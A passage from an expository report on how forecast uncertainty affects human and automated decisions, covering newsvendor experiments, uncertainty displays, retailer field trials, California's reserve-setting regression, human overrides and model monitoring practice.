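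Describing uncertainty in words can make forecasts and decisions worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast demand for six phones and tablets from 20 weeks of simulated sales, then divided a capacity of 750 units among them. About two-thirds of the students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The forecasts of students who read scenarios missed the true average by about 24 units, compared with 17 for the other students and 11 for a commercial forecasting program. Their production decisions were also further from the optimum. They seemed to believe whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and to discount the other.

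The students also estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate each student's implied standard deviation. Among students without scenarios, it averaged about 4.8 units for the steady products and 5.4 for the volatile ones, while the true values were 12.5 and 25. These students were overconfident about every product and hardly distinguished between steady and volatile ones, even though they could see a chart of past sales. A planner who sees only a point forecast is therefore unlikely to judge the uncertainty in each case well, so a model's estimates could help.

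### The pull towards average demand

People also have trouble when they know the distribution exactly. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked MBA students to order an imaginary product for 30 rounds. They told the students that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12, and leftover units were worthless. Each unit cost 3 in the high-profit condition and 9 in the low-profit one, so the best orders were 225 and 75.

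Before each order, students could look up the profit distribution for any quantity, as a table or a graph, and the probability that the quantity would run out. They still ordered too much of the low-profit product and too little of the high-profit one, erring towards the average demand of 150 in both cases. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a replication at two universities that found the same pattern.

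| Participants | Average order, high profit (best 225) | Average order, low profit (best 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, first experiment (33) | 176.7 | 134.1 |
| Duke, students trained in this problem (20) | 186.9 | 142.2 |
| Cornell, 2021 (40) | 196.3 | 131.3 |
| Texas at Dallas, 2021 (40) | 177.5 | 134.5 |

The trained students had spent a two-hour class on the problem the year before, but the class made little difference. The orders also did not move closer to the optimum over 15 rounds with feedback.

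Always ordering the first group's average quantity would lose 5% of the maximum expected profit in the high-profit condition and 61% in the low-profit one. Individual students did worse than that on average, because their orders differed widely and the loss grows with the square of the error. A calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the students, who had the full demand distribution, achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over ordering 150 every time. Demand had the same distribution in every round, so a fixed margin tuned for each condition would have achieved all of it.

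Neither fear of risk nor dislike of running out explains the pull towards the average, because the first would make people order too little of both products and the second too much of both. The pull remained when Schweitzer and Cachon ran a version with demand between 901 and 1,200, in which no order could lose money. People may order near the average to avoid the regret of seeing a large gap between their order and actual demand, or they may start from the average and adjust too little. Both explanations fit the data, and under either one a more accurate distribution wouldn't solve the problem.

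Later researchers tried many ways to correct this effect. According to Davis and Flicker, Bolton and Katok (2008) extended the task to 100 rounds, cut the number of possible orders to three, and showed people what the other orders would have earned, but the effect persisted. Professional purchasing managers show it too.

Much more practice may reduce the pull-to-center bias. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, participants made decisions in an almost continuous stream, which gave them far more experience than participants in earlier experiments had. The bias shrank substantially or disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary version of the task. Repeated feedback on the same decision seemed to matter more than the chance to try many strategies. A planner who orders a product once a week gets feedback only 52 times a year,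 and demand may change in the meantime, so the study supports training on a simulator more than learning on the job.

### Displays that did help

The most encouraging results come from tasks that are less like stock control. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested ten displays for a bus-arrival app, including one with no uncertainty estimate. The analysis covers 408 people recruited online through Mechanical Turk, about 40 per display. Each participant made up to 40 decisions about when to go to the bus stop. Participants earned coins for time spent on worthwhile activities, such as watching television at home, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. Missing the bus left them less time at their destination. Participants learned the outcome after every decision, and their coins determined their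 bonus.

The best display was a quantile dotplot with 50 dots. Each dot stands for a 2% chance that the bus will arrive at about the time the dot marks. If three dots lie to the left of the eight-minute mark, a rider who arrives at eight minutes has a 6% chance of missing the bus. Riders can count dots instead of calculating the probability, which people find difficult.

By the last trial, the choices of people with this display had an expected payoff 97% as high as the best possible. That was 5 percentage points higher than for people who saw only a predicted time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each arrival time did nearly as well.

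Other formats were less successful. People told in a sentence when the bus had an 85% chance of having arrived barely improved with practice, and did about as well as people given no uncertainty estimate. Sentences using 60% and 99% chances worked better. With an ordinary interval plot, the researchers' statistical model still predicted that some final decisions would be worth less than 70% of the optimum. That is discouraging for planning software, since intervals are perhaps the most common display of uncertainty.

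The experiment does not show whether a fixed margin would have been enough. The researchers chose arrival distributions that were neither very narrow nor very wide, so always leaving a few minutes earlier than the prediction suggests might have worked well. The group without uncertainty estimates had 40 rounds to find such a margin and hardly improved. The dotplot therefore beat the margins people found for themselves, but an app could also calculate a margin and display "be at the stop in eight minutes".

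Adding a point forecast to a display may weaken the effect a little. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four types of uncertainty display with and without a marked average, and found that marking the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The bias was consistent with people paying less attention to the uncertainty. In pilot tests of the bus displays, including the most likely arrival time made little difference.

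Uncertainty estimates also helped people who used weather forecasts. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked people to play the manager of a road-maintenance company who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who saw uncertainty estimates made better decisions than people who saw only the predicted temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more, and forecast errors did less to discourage them from acting.

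Deciding whether to salt takes less work than choosing an order quantity. Suppose salting costs 1,000 and an untreated freeze costs 6,000. The manager should then salt whenever the probability of freezing is above 1/6. If the forecast is "30% chance of freezing", the manager only has to compare 30% with 1/6, but if it is a predicted low of 1°C, the manager has to guess the probability. The uncertainty estimate can also vary from night to night, because modern weather models can estimate the likely error of each individual forecast, as Roulston, Bolton and colleagues explain in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. A loan officer who sees a default probability and knows the cut-off also has only one comparison to make.

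Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, writes that earlier research showed people make better weather-related decisions when given probabilities, but that it is unclear whether all users benefit equally.

### The most that a display could add

Many studies of AI-assisted decisions measure how often people are right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is a poor measure of decision quality. A sensible decision can turn out badly by chance, and accuracy gives every error the same weight.

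In the benchmark section's lending example, accepting only the safer half of the applicants earned 200 per applicant with 65% accuracy. A loan officer who accepted everyone would be right 75% of the time but lose an average of 500.

Hullman and colleagues judge a decision by its expected loss, given what the person could have known. Fernandes and colleagues similarly scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible bus arrival times, not by whether the bus happened to come early.

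This approach also gives a way to calculate the most that a display could achieve. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each possible display goes with each outcome and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of the display is

Δ = R₀ − R,

where R₀ is the ideal user's expected loss without the display and R is the expected loss with it. Without any information about individual applicants, the ideal loan officer would refuse everyone and earn nothing. With a display that identifies the safer half, the same officer would earn 200, so Δ is 200 per applicant. If real officers earn 80 with this display, they have achieved 40% of its potential, and a better design or more training might gain them up to 120 more. If Δ were only 5, improving the display would be a waste of effort.

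When a display adds uncertainty to an existing point forecast, the ideal user should start with that forecast. An ideal planner who sees only point forecasts still knows how wrong past forecasts were, and would add the margin that minimises the expected cost. If forecasts of every size are about equally reliable, this margin is a tuned fixed margin. Applied this way, Hullman and colleagues' method leads to the same comparison as the tests on past data.

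An ideal planner who can't otherwise tell the earlier steady and volatile products apart would save about 3% by using uncertainty estimates when the costs are 4 and 2, the same ratio as in the production experiment. The saving would be 22% at costs of 18 and 2. An experiment with costs of 4 and 2 would need many participants to detect the 3% saving, even if they all used the display perfectly. Researchers who calculate Δ before recruiting participants can choose costs and products that make a useful result possible.

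### Confidence scores and prediction sets

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to judge from census data whether a person had a high income, with help from a model's prediction. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people decide when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. To correct a model's doubtful predictions, people need knowledge that the model lacks. A loan officer who learns that the model is unsure about an applicant, but has only the same thin credit file to read, does not have that knowledge.

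Trust in forecasts can also rise without good reason. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal describe a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which scenarios made people more confident in their point forecasts but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

With conformal prediction sets, users don't have to interpret a probability, but they also can't see which of the listed outcomes is more likely. In the first section's loan example, applicants with default risks of 35% and 65% would both get a set containing "repays" and "defaults". Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who wants the best average result has no single best way to act on such a set alone. Users might treat every outcome in the set as equally likely, which would put both applicants' default risk at 50%. They may also assume that 95% coverage applies to the case in front of them, when it is an average over all cases.

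Prediction sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. In an image-labelling experiment that Dongping Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, some participants chose a label themselves and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set first to narrow down the possibilities. A maintenance engineer might use a list of likely faults in either way.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) showed some people conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, and showed others sets that always had the same number of answers. This is close to comparing case-specific uncertainty with a fixed margin. Both kinds of set had the same average coverage, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. The varying length of the list therefore helped them, either by signalling doubt or by removing unnecessary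 options from easy cases.

However, Hullman and colleagues describe the effects in this and similar experiments as relatively small, even where researchers expected conformal sets to do well. In one comparison with fixed-length lists, the largest difference in accuracy was about 4 percentage points, for images unlike those the model had trained on. The tasks had no costs for stock, default or delay, so these percentages can't be converted into money for a lender or a shop.

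### Showing the uncertainty or recommending an action

Instead of showing an interval from 80 to 120, software could recommend an order of 113. The best argument for this is that people most often go wrong when they convert an interval into an order. The students who knew that demand ranged from 1 to 300 had all the information they needed, and a recommendation to order 225 would have given them the answer they failed to work out. The software can still use case-specific uncertainty by calculating a larger margin for a volatile product. It could also use a tuned fixed margin, and the planner's task would be the same.

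A recommended order depends on the costs and information used to calculate it. If the software assumes that a shortage costs 18 but a particular customer will cancel a large contract over one late delivery, the recommended order of 113 is too low. The planner can't correct for this without knowing the spread of the demand forecast. Planners who see only the recommendation also can't tell that a slightly different order may be almost as good. In this example, any order between 111 and 115 has an expected cost within about 2% of the minimum, so rounding to a convenient quantity in that range adds very little cost.

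Private knowledge matters even more in lending. Hullman and colleagues note that a probability can be calibrated given the model's inputs and still be wrong for someone who has more information. If an applicant with an estimated risk of 12% has just told the underwriter about losing their job, the underwriter should not treat 12% as the risk. But experts may also overrate what they know. When a person has no information beyond the model's, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions.

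The best recommendation to give a person may differ from the one a fully automatic system should follow. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested this in an experiment on choosing job candidates. When people received recommendations from an algorithm designed to decide by itself, they did no better than people or the algorithm alone. When the recommendations were designed to complement human decisions, people did better than either, and more than 81% of their decisions were correct. They often overrode the algorithm on engineering candidates, and were usually right to do so. A simpler version of the complementary recommendations worked at least as well as the theoretically best version.

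These people were useful because they had information the algorithm lacked, but their choices also contained a lot of random error. A planner who overrides the recommended order whenever it feels wrong may add both information and error, so an organisation needs a way to use the planner's information without adding the error.

*Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* reports three laboratory experiments on stock orders. People either placed an order directly or gave a point forecast, an estimate of the uncertainty and a service level, from which the order was calculated. Splitting the task could improve performance because people no longer had to turn these answers into an order themselves. It did not always help, because people tended to set the service level too high when the best level was below 50%, and random errors in their answers outweighed the benefit when demand was very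 uncertain. When suggested quantities were added, splitting the task was the better method more generally.

For a planner, this could mean correcting the forecast when a rival shop is about to close, or raising the service level for an important customer, while the software calculates the order. The model can supply the spread, which the students in the production experiment judged badly. The planner then doesn't have to turn an interval into an order, but the organisation still benefits from what the planner knows about demand or costs.

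## Field trials and records of deployed systems

A live trial of an ordering system involves real suppliers and customers, so its results include effects that a test on past data has to assume or leave out, such as late deliveries and staff changing orders. Large online retailers are well placed to run such trials because they can put some products on a new system and keep the rest on the old one. Judging whether uncertainty estimates contributed to a gain requires knowing what the old system did.

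### Replenishment trials at three online retailers

In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues report a 30-day trial at the Chinese retailer JD.com in spring 2020. The new system was a neural network that computed order quantities directly from sales and delivery records. It learned from past orders, each labelled with the quantity that would have been cheapest in hindsight. It set orders for 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse. The control group was an equal number of similar combinations on JD.com's existing system, which already allowed for uncertainty by forecasting demand and delivery times and then setting orders using a critical ratio, which was 88% for these products.

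Total inventory cost was 40.4% lower with the new system. However, JD.com's marketing and retail staff had volunteered the treated products, so assignment was not random. In the month before the trial, when both groups used the old system, these products already had 12.5% lower holding costs, which accounts for nearly half of the later gap in holding costs. Adjusted for such earlier differences, total cost was about 37% lower.

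That is still a large gain, but the network replaced the forecasts, the treatment of delivery times and the ordering rule at once. In a separate test on past data, ordering from a predicted distribution of demand cost about 1% more than ordering from day-by-day point forecasts. This doesn't settle what the uncertainty estimate was worth, because the point-forecast method also planned over several days, and Qi and colleagues reported both methods at whichever predicted quantile gave the lowest cost.

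Amazon's evidence is stronger because it assigned products at random. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a 26-week trial with 10,000 products. One group followed a policy that a neural network had learned in a simulator built from past sales. The control group followed Amazon's production system, a newsvendor rule, which sets orders from the distribution of demand. The learned policy reduced inventory by 12% (± 6 percentage points), with no detectable change in revenue.

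*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports the same trial with a slightly different estimate and adds two later ones. The later trials tested a policy trained in a simulator that also allowed for suppliers delivering less than the retailer ordered. The control group again used the production system. Reward is roughly sales revenue minus the cost of purchases.

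| Change compared with the production system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | not detectable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Sales | not detectable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In trial 2, the new policy held 11% more stock and sold 3.4% more. The old system might have achieved some of that sales gain by holding more of every product. For trial 3, the researchers chose a policy that they expected to hold about as much stock as the old system, so its 2.7% sales gain is better evidence that the policy put stock in the right places.

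The live gains were at most a fifth of those in simulation. On past data, the policy from the later trials had earned 17.8% more than a newsvendor rule, while a policy trained without incomplete deliveries had earned 9.6% more. The difference suggests that modeling uncertain supply better increases earnings. But the test used the same kind of simulator that the higher-earning policy had trained in, and no live trial compared the two policies directly.

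Alibaba has gone furthest in deployment. By October 2025, a learned policy managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse on its shopping site Tmall, according to Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *DeepStock*. A pilot in July 2024 covered 10% of imported products, chosen because their inventory was in poor shape. Their average time in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to the other imported products, and stockouts also became rarer. Products chosen when they are doing badly tend to improve somewhat under any system, so this comparison probably overstates the policy's benefit.

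In April 2025, Alibaba moved nearly all products to the new policy and compared the results with a simulation of its old systems. Imported products spent one day less in stock and domestic products two days less, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Xie and colleagues attribute the larger gain for domestic products partly to the more naive system previously used for them. Alibaba estimates that the change saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, on an average inventory of 5 billion yuan.

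All three learned policies may use case-specific uncertainty internally, as a decision-focused forecast does, by ordering more of a volatile product than of a steady one. But none of the trials kept the forecast the same and changed only the margin, so they can't show how much of the gain came from using case-specific uncertainty.

### A closer comparison in California's electricity market

The California Independent System Operator keeps generating capacity in reserve in case net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, differs from a forecast made shortly before. Until February 2023, it set this reserve from past forecast errors alone. For each hour of the day, it took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the errors over the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. This was close to a fixed margin, because calm and stormy days got the same reserve.

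The operator then switched to a form of quantile regression, which predicts the same two percentiles from current forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. Stakeholders had asked it to take weather forecasts into account (Motley, 2024, *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*). In a simulation before the launch, the new method covered about as many errors as the old one with less reserve on average (Zhou, 2022, *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*).

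Jeong (2023), an analyst in the operator's market monitoring department, rebuilt the model and compared the two methods in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*. The comparison needed no random assignment because the size of the reserve does not affect the forecast errors. The regression required slightly less reserve, and the old method covered slightly more of the errors. According to a California ISO (2023) presentation, the regression lowered the requirement by 2% and coverage by 1% between 4 pm and 9 pm. When the reserve was too small, the shortfall was 13% larger than with the old method.

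Jeong's statistical tests suggest that the regression added so little because the forecasts of demand and weather poorly predicted the size of the errors. Only 35% of its coefficients were distinguishable from zero. The model also had few extreme cases to fit, since a weekend estimate used about 205 observations, and the most extreme 2.5% of these is about five. Jeong also found an error in the model's specification and another in the data that the operator had used to choose it, which weakens the evidence from before the launch.

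Jeong recommended that the operator consider returning to the old method until it had a better one. The operator adapted the regression for day-ahead planning in July 2023, and the California ISO Department of Market Monitoring (2023) found that requirements and costs then appeared to rise. The regression was still in use in late 2025, as Narasimhan (2025) shows in *2025 Q3 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report*.

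This is a poor result for case-specific estimates, but it comes from one flawed model with little data. A better model might help more. The comparison also measures coverage and megawatts instead of cost, and neither method was tuned to the costs of a shortage. The old method already distinguished between hours of the day, which seems to have captured most of what the regression could predict.

Little money was directly at stake, either. Payments for this reserve were less than $10,000 a month in December 2025 and January 2026, according to figures in California ISO's *Section 12 Flexible Ramping Product*. The estimates may matter more in their second use, a test that limits an area's electricity trade with its neighbours if the area has too little capacity.

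Simple methods can also fail in operation. According to a California ISO report, the monitoring department discovered in February 2018 that the operator had miscalculated the uncertainty component of its reserve requirements. The error pushed the requirements in the opposite direction from the expected change in net load.

### When people override the system

In most companies, staff can change the software's recommendations. A good uncertainty estimate could help them decide when to do so, if they can improve the recommendations where the model's uncertainty is high.

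Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted a computer's forecasts by hand. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. This is likely because planners make large changes when they know about something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when they just feel the number looks wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

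Supermarket managers also seem to use information that their ordering software doesn't. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five stores of one chain. They found that managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. Demand uncertainty helped explain which orders they moved, as did pack size and shelf space. The researchers conclude that the managers improved on the system by considering factors it left out. These findings don't show that the managers gained more on products with uncertain demand.

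Other studies are less favourable. In a field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers often postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* warns that discretion can cause stockouts because of managers' cognitive limits. One example is censorship bias, in which managers mistake recorded sales for demand and so order too little again after a stockout.

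In an experiment at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of the software's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

The model's uncertainty alone is a weak reason to involve a person, who also needs relevant knowledge. The merchants helped with growing products, whose short sales histories give the model little data, but they made results worse for declining products, which can also be hard to forecast. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a George Mason University account of the experiment, suggests that buyers instead use their knowledge to choose which products to stock, while the algorithm decides how much of each to send to each store.

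A company could test directly whether overrides help more in uncertain cases. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran pricing experiments that varied whether people's proposed changes took effect. One of these experiments covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. A retailer could do the same with orders by applying a random half of the overrides. It could then compare the benefit between products with wide prediction intervals and those with narrow ones.

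### Referrals and alerts in daily use

When a system refers uncertain cases to people, its records can make those people look less accurate than the model because they get the harder cases. Suppose a lender's model refers 15% of applications to underwriters and decides the rest. If the underwriters are wrong on 12% of their cases and the model is wrong on 4% of its own, those rates don't show which would be more accurate on the same applications.

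The value of the reviews depends on how often the model would have been wrong on those same 1,500 referred cases. If it would have been wrong on 20% of them, the reviews prevent 120 errors a month, or about one for every four hours of work. To measure this, the lender has to record what the model would have decided on every referred case. It also has to send underwriters a random sample of the cases with low estimated uncertainty. If reviews prevent errors at the same rate in that sample, the uncertainty estimate is selecting cases no better than chance.

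Even then, the lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is also a limitation of tests on past data. The lender also needs to monitor the referral rate. If it jumped from 15% to 40%, reviews would take more than 1,300 hours a month, and the team might make errors at a different rate than in quieter months.

Maintenance alerts have a different problem because failures are rare. Suppose five of 1,000 machines will fail in a given month, and the model flags four of them along with 2% of the healthy machines, or about 20. Only one alert in six is genuine. Technicians who check several machines and find nothing wrong may start to ignore the alerts. If they ignore half of them at random, the programme prevents an average of two failures a month instead of four, and a log that lists only completed repairs would not reveal this.

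False alarms are hard to recognise because replacing a part prevents the team from seeing when it would have failed, although wear on the removed part gives some indication. Ignored alerts are more informative because the machine keeps running, but technicians probably ignore the ones that look least serious. A maintenance team therefore needs a record of every alert, what the technician did and what happened next. An uncertainty estimate could help by ranking the alerts, but a fair test would compare it with a single alert threshold tuned to the costs of inspection and failure.

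### Why causal evidence is scarce

Companies run trials to decide whether to adopt a system, and they can decide that without knowing which part of it works. Besides its uncertainty component, Alibaba's new policy had richer data on products and suppliers, larger networks and automated tuning. A version with only the uncertainty component removed would have taken time and money to build and would probably have interested few people outside research.

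Commercial secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their paper, like those on JD.com and Amazon, omits many details for confidentiality. In California, the vendor of the regression model did not give statistical diagnostics even to the grid operator, which is one reason Jeong had to replicate the model. Companies can also choose which trials to publish, and publishing a failed trial would be bad publicity.

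Even a company willing to run a maintenance trial may have too few failures to compare two replacement rules. Suppose 1% of parts fail before replacement under a tuned fixed margin, and a case-specific rule would halve that. A trial would need about 4,700 parts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Decisions also affect the data that later models learn from. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so within a few months the policy is learning from the results of its own orders, including days when stockouts kept sales below demand. Long trials have another problem if one model learns from both groups' data, because the new rule then affects the control group's forecasts too.

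### A trial that would isolate the estimate

A retailer could measure the value of case-specific uncertainty by using one forecasting model for all products and randomly assigning each product to one of three ordering rules:

- order the point forecast;
- add a tuned fixed margin to the forecast;
- add a margin calculated from the model's uncertainty estimate for that product and week.

The company should tune the fixed and case-specific margins on the same past data with the same costs, then keep them unchanged until the trial ends. If it already knows that promotions are harder to forecast, the fixed rule should have a separate margin for them. The trial mainly tests whether the case-specific rule beats the fixed one, so the company can keep the point-forecast group small, or omit it if the expected losses are too high.

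The same planners should handle all the groups and see only a recommended order, in the same format. The company would include any orders the planners change in the group's result, since planners would also change orders after a full rollout. To test whether planners benefit from seeing an interval, the company should randomly assign the display separately from the rule, so that it can distinguish their effects.

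However, products can affect each other's results. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials in which products share a warehouse. If the company alternates between rules over time, stock ordered under one rule remains when the next one starts. If it splits the products between rules, a rule that orders more takes space from the control group and looks better than it would if every product used it.

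In their model, splitting by product overstates the gain when two forecasts differ mainly in their average level, but if they differ mainly in the spread of their errors, the bias disappears as the trial grows. Two margins that are equal on average but distributed differently seem closer to the second case, so assigning whole products is probably the better design here. The company can also reserve separate warehouse space for each group.

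The trial should compare ordering rules by the total cost of shortages, leftovers and planners' time. Comparing inventory alone would favour whichever rule orders less, and comparing sales alone would favour whichever orders more.

The trial may have to be large. In the earlier two-product example, case-specific margins cut costs by 22% compared with a single margin when unit costs were 18 and 2, and by 3% when they were 4 and 2. If the standard deviation of cost across products equals the average cost, a trial needs about 320 products per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 22% saving, and about 17,000 for the 3% saving. Adjusting for each product's past costs would reduce these numbers. Amazon's first trial, with 10,000 products, measured the change in inventory only to within 6 percentage points, so a trial with similar precision on cost could easily miss a 3% saving.

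A lender could use the same design to test referrals. It would keep one model and one team of underwriters, and randomly assign applicants to one of three rules: decide by a single cut-off, refer those whose default probability falls within a fixed band around the cut-off, or refer based on how uncertain each estimate is. The two referral rules should send the same number of cases to the underwriters, because otherwise one could get better results just by using more of their time.

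## What organisations and regulators do with uncertainty

A trial like this compares written decision rules, which many organisations don't have. They monitor how well a model performs, and sometimes how uncertain its predictions are, but leave the response to whoever reads the report. In terms of the four stages described at the start, the estimate is shown on a dashboard but not used in a decision rule.

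### Surveys of practice

No survey seems to have counted both how many organisations produce probabilistic forecasts and how many use them in decision rules. The best official figures come from UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers 118 firms. Of those that use AI, 88% monitor accuracy or similar measures and 72% monitor robustness and stability. The results don't show how many firms have decided in advance what to do if one of these measures gets worse.

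In the survey, 55% of the firms' AI uses involve some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% are semi-autonomous, meaning a person oversees critical or ambiguous decisions. This is the closest available figure for deferral, but it covers everything from cybersecurity to insurance, and a firm might define "ambiguous" by the size of a loan rather than by the model's uncertainty.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the next survey in the series. About 100 firms completed it, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems these firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms say they understand the suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A lender in that position would find it hard to judge a supplier's uncertainty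 estimates, let alone write a rule for using them.

For *Exploring challenges in dimensioning safety buffers*, Hedvall, Forslund and Mattsson (2023) interviewed 20 people in six manufacturing business units of large Swedish companies. They found about 20 kinds of safety buffer, meaning extra stock, time or capacity held against unexpected changes. Staff calculated the size of only five and set the rest by judgement. In a Swedish survey from 2000, 48% of companies said they used judgement to set safety stocks and safety lead times. Six units are too few to estimate a national rate, but they had all joined a research project on safety buffers, so they probably give the subject more attention than most.

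*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of a live online marketplace, asserts without giving a count that most forecasting systems in commercial use supply intervals. In the marketplace's own system, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 92% for customers with smooth demand. They were least reliable for the customers who were hardest to forecast, for whom a case-specific margin should help most.

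Consultancy surveys are weaker evidence because consultancies sell solutions to the problems they find. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 180 planning leaders. More than 70% of the companies had invested in advanced planning software, but only a fraction of the intended planners used it consistently, and many others went back to spreadsheets. Maintenance practice seems even less well documented.

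### How monitoring usually works

A typical monitoring system calculates a few statistics every month, compares each with a threshold and shows the result on a dashboard in green, amber or red. A committee reviews the model once or twice a year.

In credit scoring, a common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the lender built the model. The lender divides applicants into bands by predicted risk. If e is a band's share of the original data and a is its share of recent applicants, then

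PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e).

Here is a hypothetical example with three bands.

| Predicted default risk | Original share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 40% | 25% | 0.07 |
| 5% to 15% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Above 15% | 20% | 35% | 0.08 |

The total is 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no attention and one above 0.25 indicates a major change, so this model would be rated amber.

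A lender can get an amber result while making good decisions. If the model still predicts risk correctly, the lender is getting more high-risk applicants, and its existing cut-off already refuses more of them. The index would also be 0.15 if the two sets of shares were swapped, which would mean applicants had become safer.

More seriously, the index can stay at zero even when decisions have become much worse. Suppose a recession raises every applicant's default risk by half but leaves their files unchanged. An applicant with a predicted risk of 14% now has a true risk of 21%. With the payoffs and the 16.7% cut-off from the earlier example, the lender still accepts this applicant and loses 260 on average. With 500 such loans a month, waiting three months for the next review costs 390,000. Comparing predicted with actual defaults would reveal the problem, but defaults take time to appear, so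 a lender would also have to watch for early missed payments.

The usual thresholds also don't account for the cost of a wrong decision or for sample size. With ten bands and 100 recent applicants, the PSI averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, so a small lender would often reach the amber threshold of 0.1 by chance. With 10,000 applicants, the average is below 0.001, and a large lender could detect a real change long before the index reached 0.1.

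### Why an alert often changes nothing

An alert concerns the whole model, but an underwriter decides about one applicant, so someone has to decide whether a PSI of 0.15 calls for a lower cut-off, more referrals or no change. Often this is nobody's job. Hedvall and colleagues found that no one in any of the six units had overall responsibility for safety buffers. Staff rated ten problems from 1 to 5 on how much each mattered and how far it was present, and this lack of responsibility was the only one for which 5 was the most common answer on both.

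UK financial firms are more likely to have formally made someone responsible for AI. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had a person accountable for their AI framework, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

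Even when responsibility is clear, there may be no agreed action to take. At one Swedish company, a chief executive had set a safety lead time long ago, and staff described it as "untouchable". At another, managers discovered that some lead times still reflected a risk perceived three years earlier. The wholesaler in the study had automated the most. Its software recalculated safety stock every day, but staff seldom updated the service level used in the calculation and were not allowed to adjust the result. When deliveries fell short, they ordered earlier than the software recommended, which added a second safety buffer outside the system.

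Acting on an alert also costs money, since it can require more underwriters or more stock. A manager at one of the Swedish companies said they would like to adjust their buffers but usually couldn't afford to.

Plans and bonuses based on a single number make this worse. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 100 units and costs of 18 per unit short and 2 per unit left over, the best order is 113, which leaves the shop with extra stock in nine weeks out of ten. A planner who orders 113 but is judged against the plan of 100 will look wasteful most of the time, although the order is right. Hedvall and colleagues describe the same conflict among top managers, who want little money tied up in stock, reliable deliveries and fully used capacity, and who change the buffers depending on which goal has their attention. One manager said that the budget "has a tendency to override the facts". A company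 can also end up with too much protection when each department adds its own buffer to meet its own target.

### The margin of conservatism

A bank's capital absorbs its losses, and EU supervisors allow some banks to calculate how much they need from their own estimates of default risk. EU law requires these banks to add a margin of conservatism to each estimate to cover the expected range of estimation errors. The margin must be larger when a bank has less data.

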